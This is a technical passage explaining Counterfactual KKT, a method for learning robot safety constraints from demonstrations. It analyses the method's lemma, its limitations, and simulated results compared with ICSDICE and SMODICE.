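Counterfactual KKT, a method Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, needs neither a grid nor known dynamics. It trains one neural network on the demonstrations to predict the robot's next state, and another to represent the constraint. It then takes a short window of a demonstration, randomly changes the actions, and uses the learned dynamics to predict where they would lead. If the changed run would get a higher reward than the demonstrator's own actions, the method treats this as evidence that the changed run violates the constraint.

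A short run can earn more simply because its bad consequences come later. The method therefore adds the value of the state in which the run ends. In the ideal version, the score of a run with H steps is

J = Σ γ^h · r(x_h, u_h) + γ^H · V*(x_H), with the sum over h = 0, …, H − 1.

Here x_h is the state and u_h the action at step h, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor. V*(x_H) is the most reward the agent can still earn from the final state without violating the constraint. If no safe continuation exists, V*(x_H) is minus infinity.

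By their Lemma 1, if a changed run scores higher than the demonstrator's actions from the same state, at least one of its H steps violates the true constraint. To see why, suppose none of them does. If the run can't be continued safely, its score is minus infinity, so it can't be higher than the demonstrator's. If it can, the run and its continuation form a safe trajectory that beats the demonstrator, which contradicts the assumption that the demonstrator is optimal.

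The value of minus infinity distinguishes a real violation from merely entering the BRT. Suppose the middle cart passes the junction and coasts for 0.5 seconds. It is then much closer to its goal, but it is 4.4 m from the wall at 8 m/s and can no longer stop before the wall. Its score is minus infinity, so the run doesn't count as evidence. If the cart coasts for 1.6 seconds instead, it goes through the wall, comes out 0.4 m behind it, and can carry on to the goal. This run does beat the side track.

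The lemma shows that a violation occurred somewhere in the run, but not in which state. It also holds if the true constraint is the BRT, because V* is the same for the failure set and the BRT when the agent must stay safe forever, so it doesn't resolve the basic ambiguity between them. It does prevent runs that only enter the BRT from becoming training examples of violations.

The practical method loses part of this benefit. V* depends on the unknown constraint, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a network trained on the returns that followed the demonstrators' states. All of those states had safe continuations, so the network may give the cart 4.4 m from the wall a high value instead of minus infinity. The run would then count as a violation. The predicted motion can also be wrong, because the dynamics network was trained only on the demonstrators' actions.

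The training loss further blurs the distinction because it raises the average constraint value over the whole run, although the lemma guarantees only one violation. In the cart's 1.6-second run, the loss raises the value at the ten states in front of the wall as much as at the five inside it. The demonstrations counteract this only at states the demonstrator visits, and it visits none of those ten.

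Zhang and colleagues checked the selected runs against the true constraints in five simulated walking and running tasks. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the runs contained a violation, and 75 to 100 per cent of all their states were violations. In the half-cheetah task, where the robot must not move too far in one direction, none of the selected runs violated the constraint at the first step, but 83 per cent did at the last. The selection rule works well on these tasks, but the loss still penalises some states that come before a violation but are not violations themselves.

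The other half of the method uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which describe how reward and constraints balance at an optimum. The full conditions link successive steps, so a wall the cart would reach later can explain why it brakes now. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the full conditions, the calculation failed on two tasks and rewards collapsed on the others. So they apply the conditions to each step separately, which removes the link between the braking and the wall.

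When the form of the constraint is known, the full conditions can be used with the learned dynamics. Tests on four robots each used one demonstration to estimate a single unknown number. This number is the lowest permitted position for the half-cheetah and the Ant, and the squared radius of an obstacle with a known centre for the other two. The table includes estimates from ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour.

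| Robot | True value | Estimate of Zhang and colleagues | ICSDICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 | not tested |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 | not tested |
| Half-cheetah | −3 | −2.98 | −1.23 |
| Ant | −3 | −2.05 | −3.99 |

Three of the four estimates are close. The estimate for the Ant would forbid almost a full unit of safe ground, an error the paper links to demonstrations that fit the optimality conditions less well. These robots have momentum, so the good estimates show that the method can find a real position limit and not just a BRT. But the assumed form of the constraint excluded speed, so this success also depends on restricting the constraint's inputs.

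Zhang and colleagues removed that help in a test in four simulated mazes, where the constraint network received both position and velocity and had to find obstacles of unknown shape. They measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions as the area the two share divided by the area that at least one of them covers. The overlap averaged 0.707 for their method, 0.425 for ICSDICE and 0.379 for SMODICE, an imitation method they adapted for the comparison. A planner using their method's maps spent between 4 and 9 per cent of its time steps inside real obstacles in each maze, compared with 14 to 21 per cent using ICSDICE's maps.

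These scores show that the method locates obstacles better than the other two, but they can't show whether it learned F or the BRT, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the overlap at zero velocity. A robot at rest outside an obstacle can stay there, so F and the BRT coincide at that speed, and a perfect copy of either would score 1. For each method, they also marked the 15 per cent of positions with the highest constraint values as unsafe, so the scores don't test where each network's own boundary would lie.

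Scoring the same networks at a higher speed would be more informative. According to the published equations of motion, the robot can reach a speed of about 0.67 along one axis, and then needs about 0.09 units to stop. This stopping distance is more than seven times the spacing of the grid used for the scores. If the robot were heading towards an obstacle at this speed, a network that had learned F would still place the boundary at the obstacle's edge, while one that had learned the BRT would place it about 0.09 units in front.
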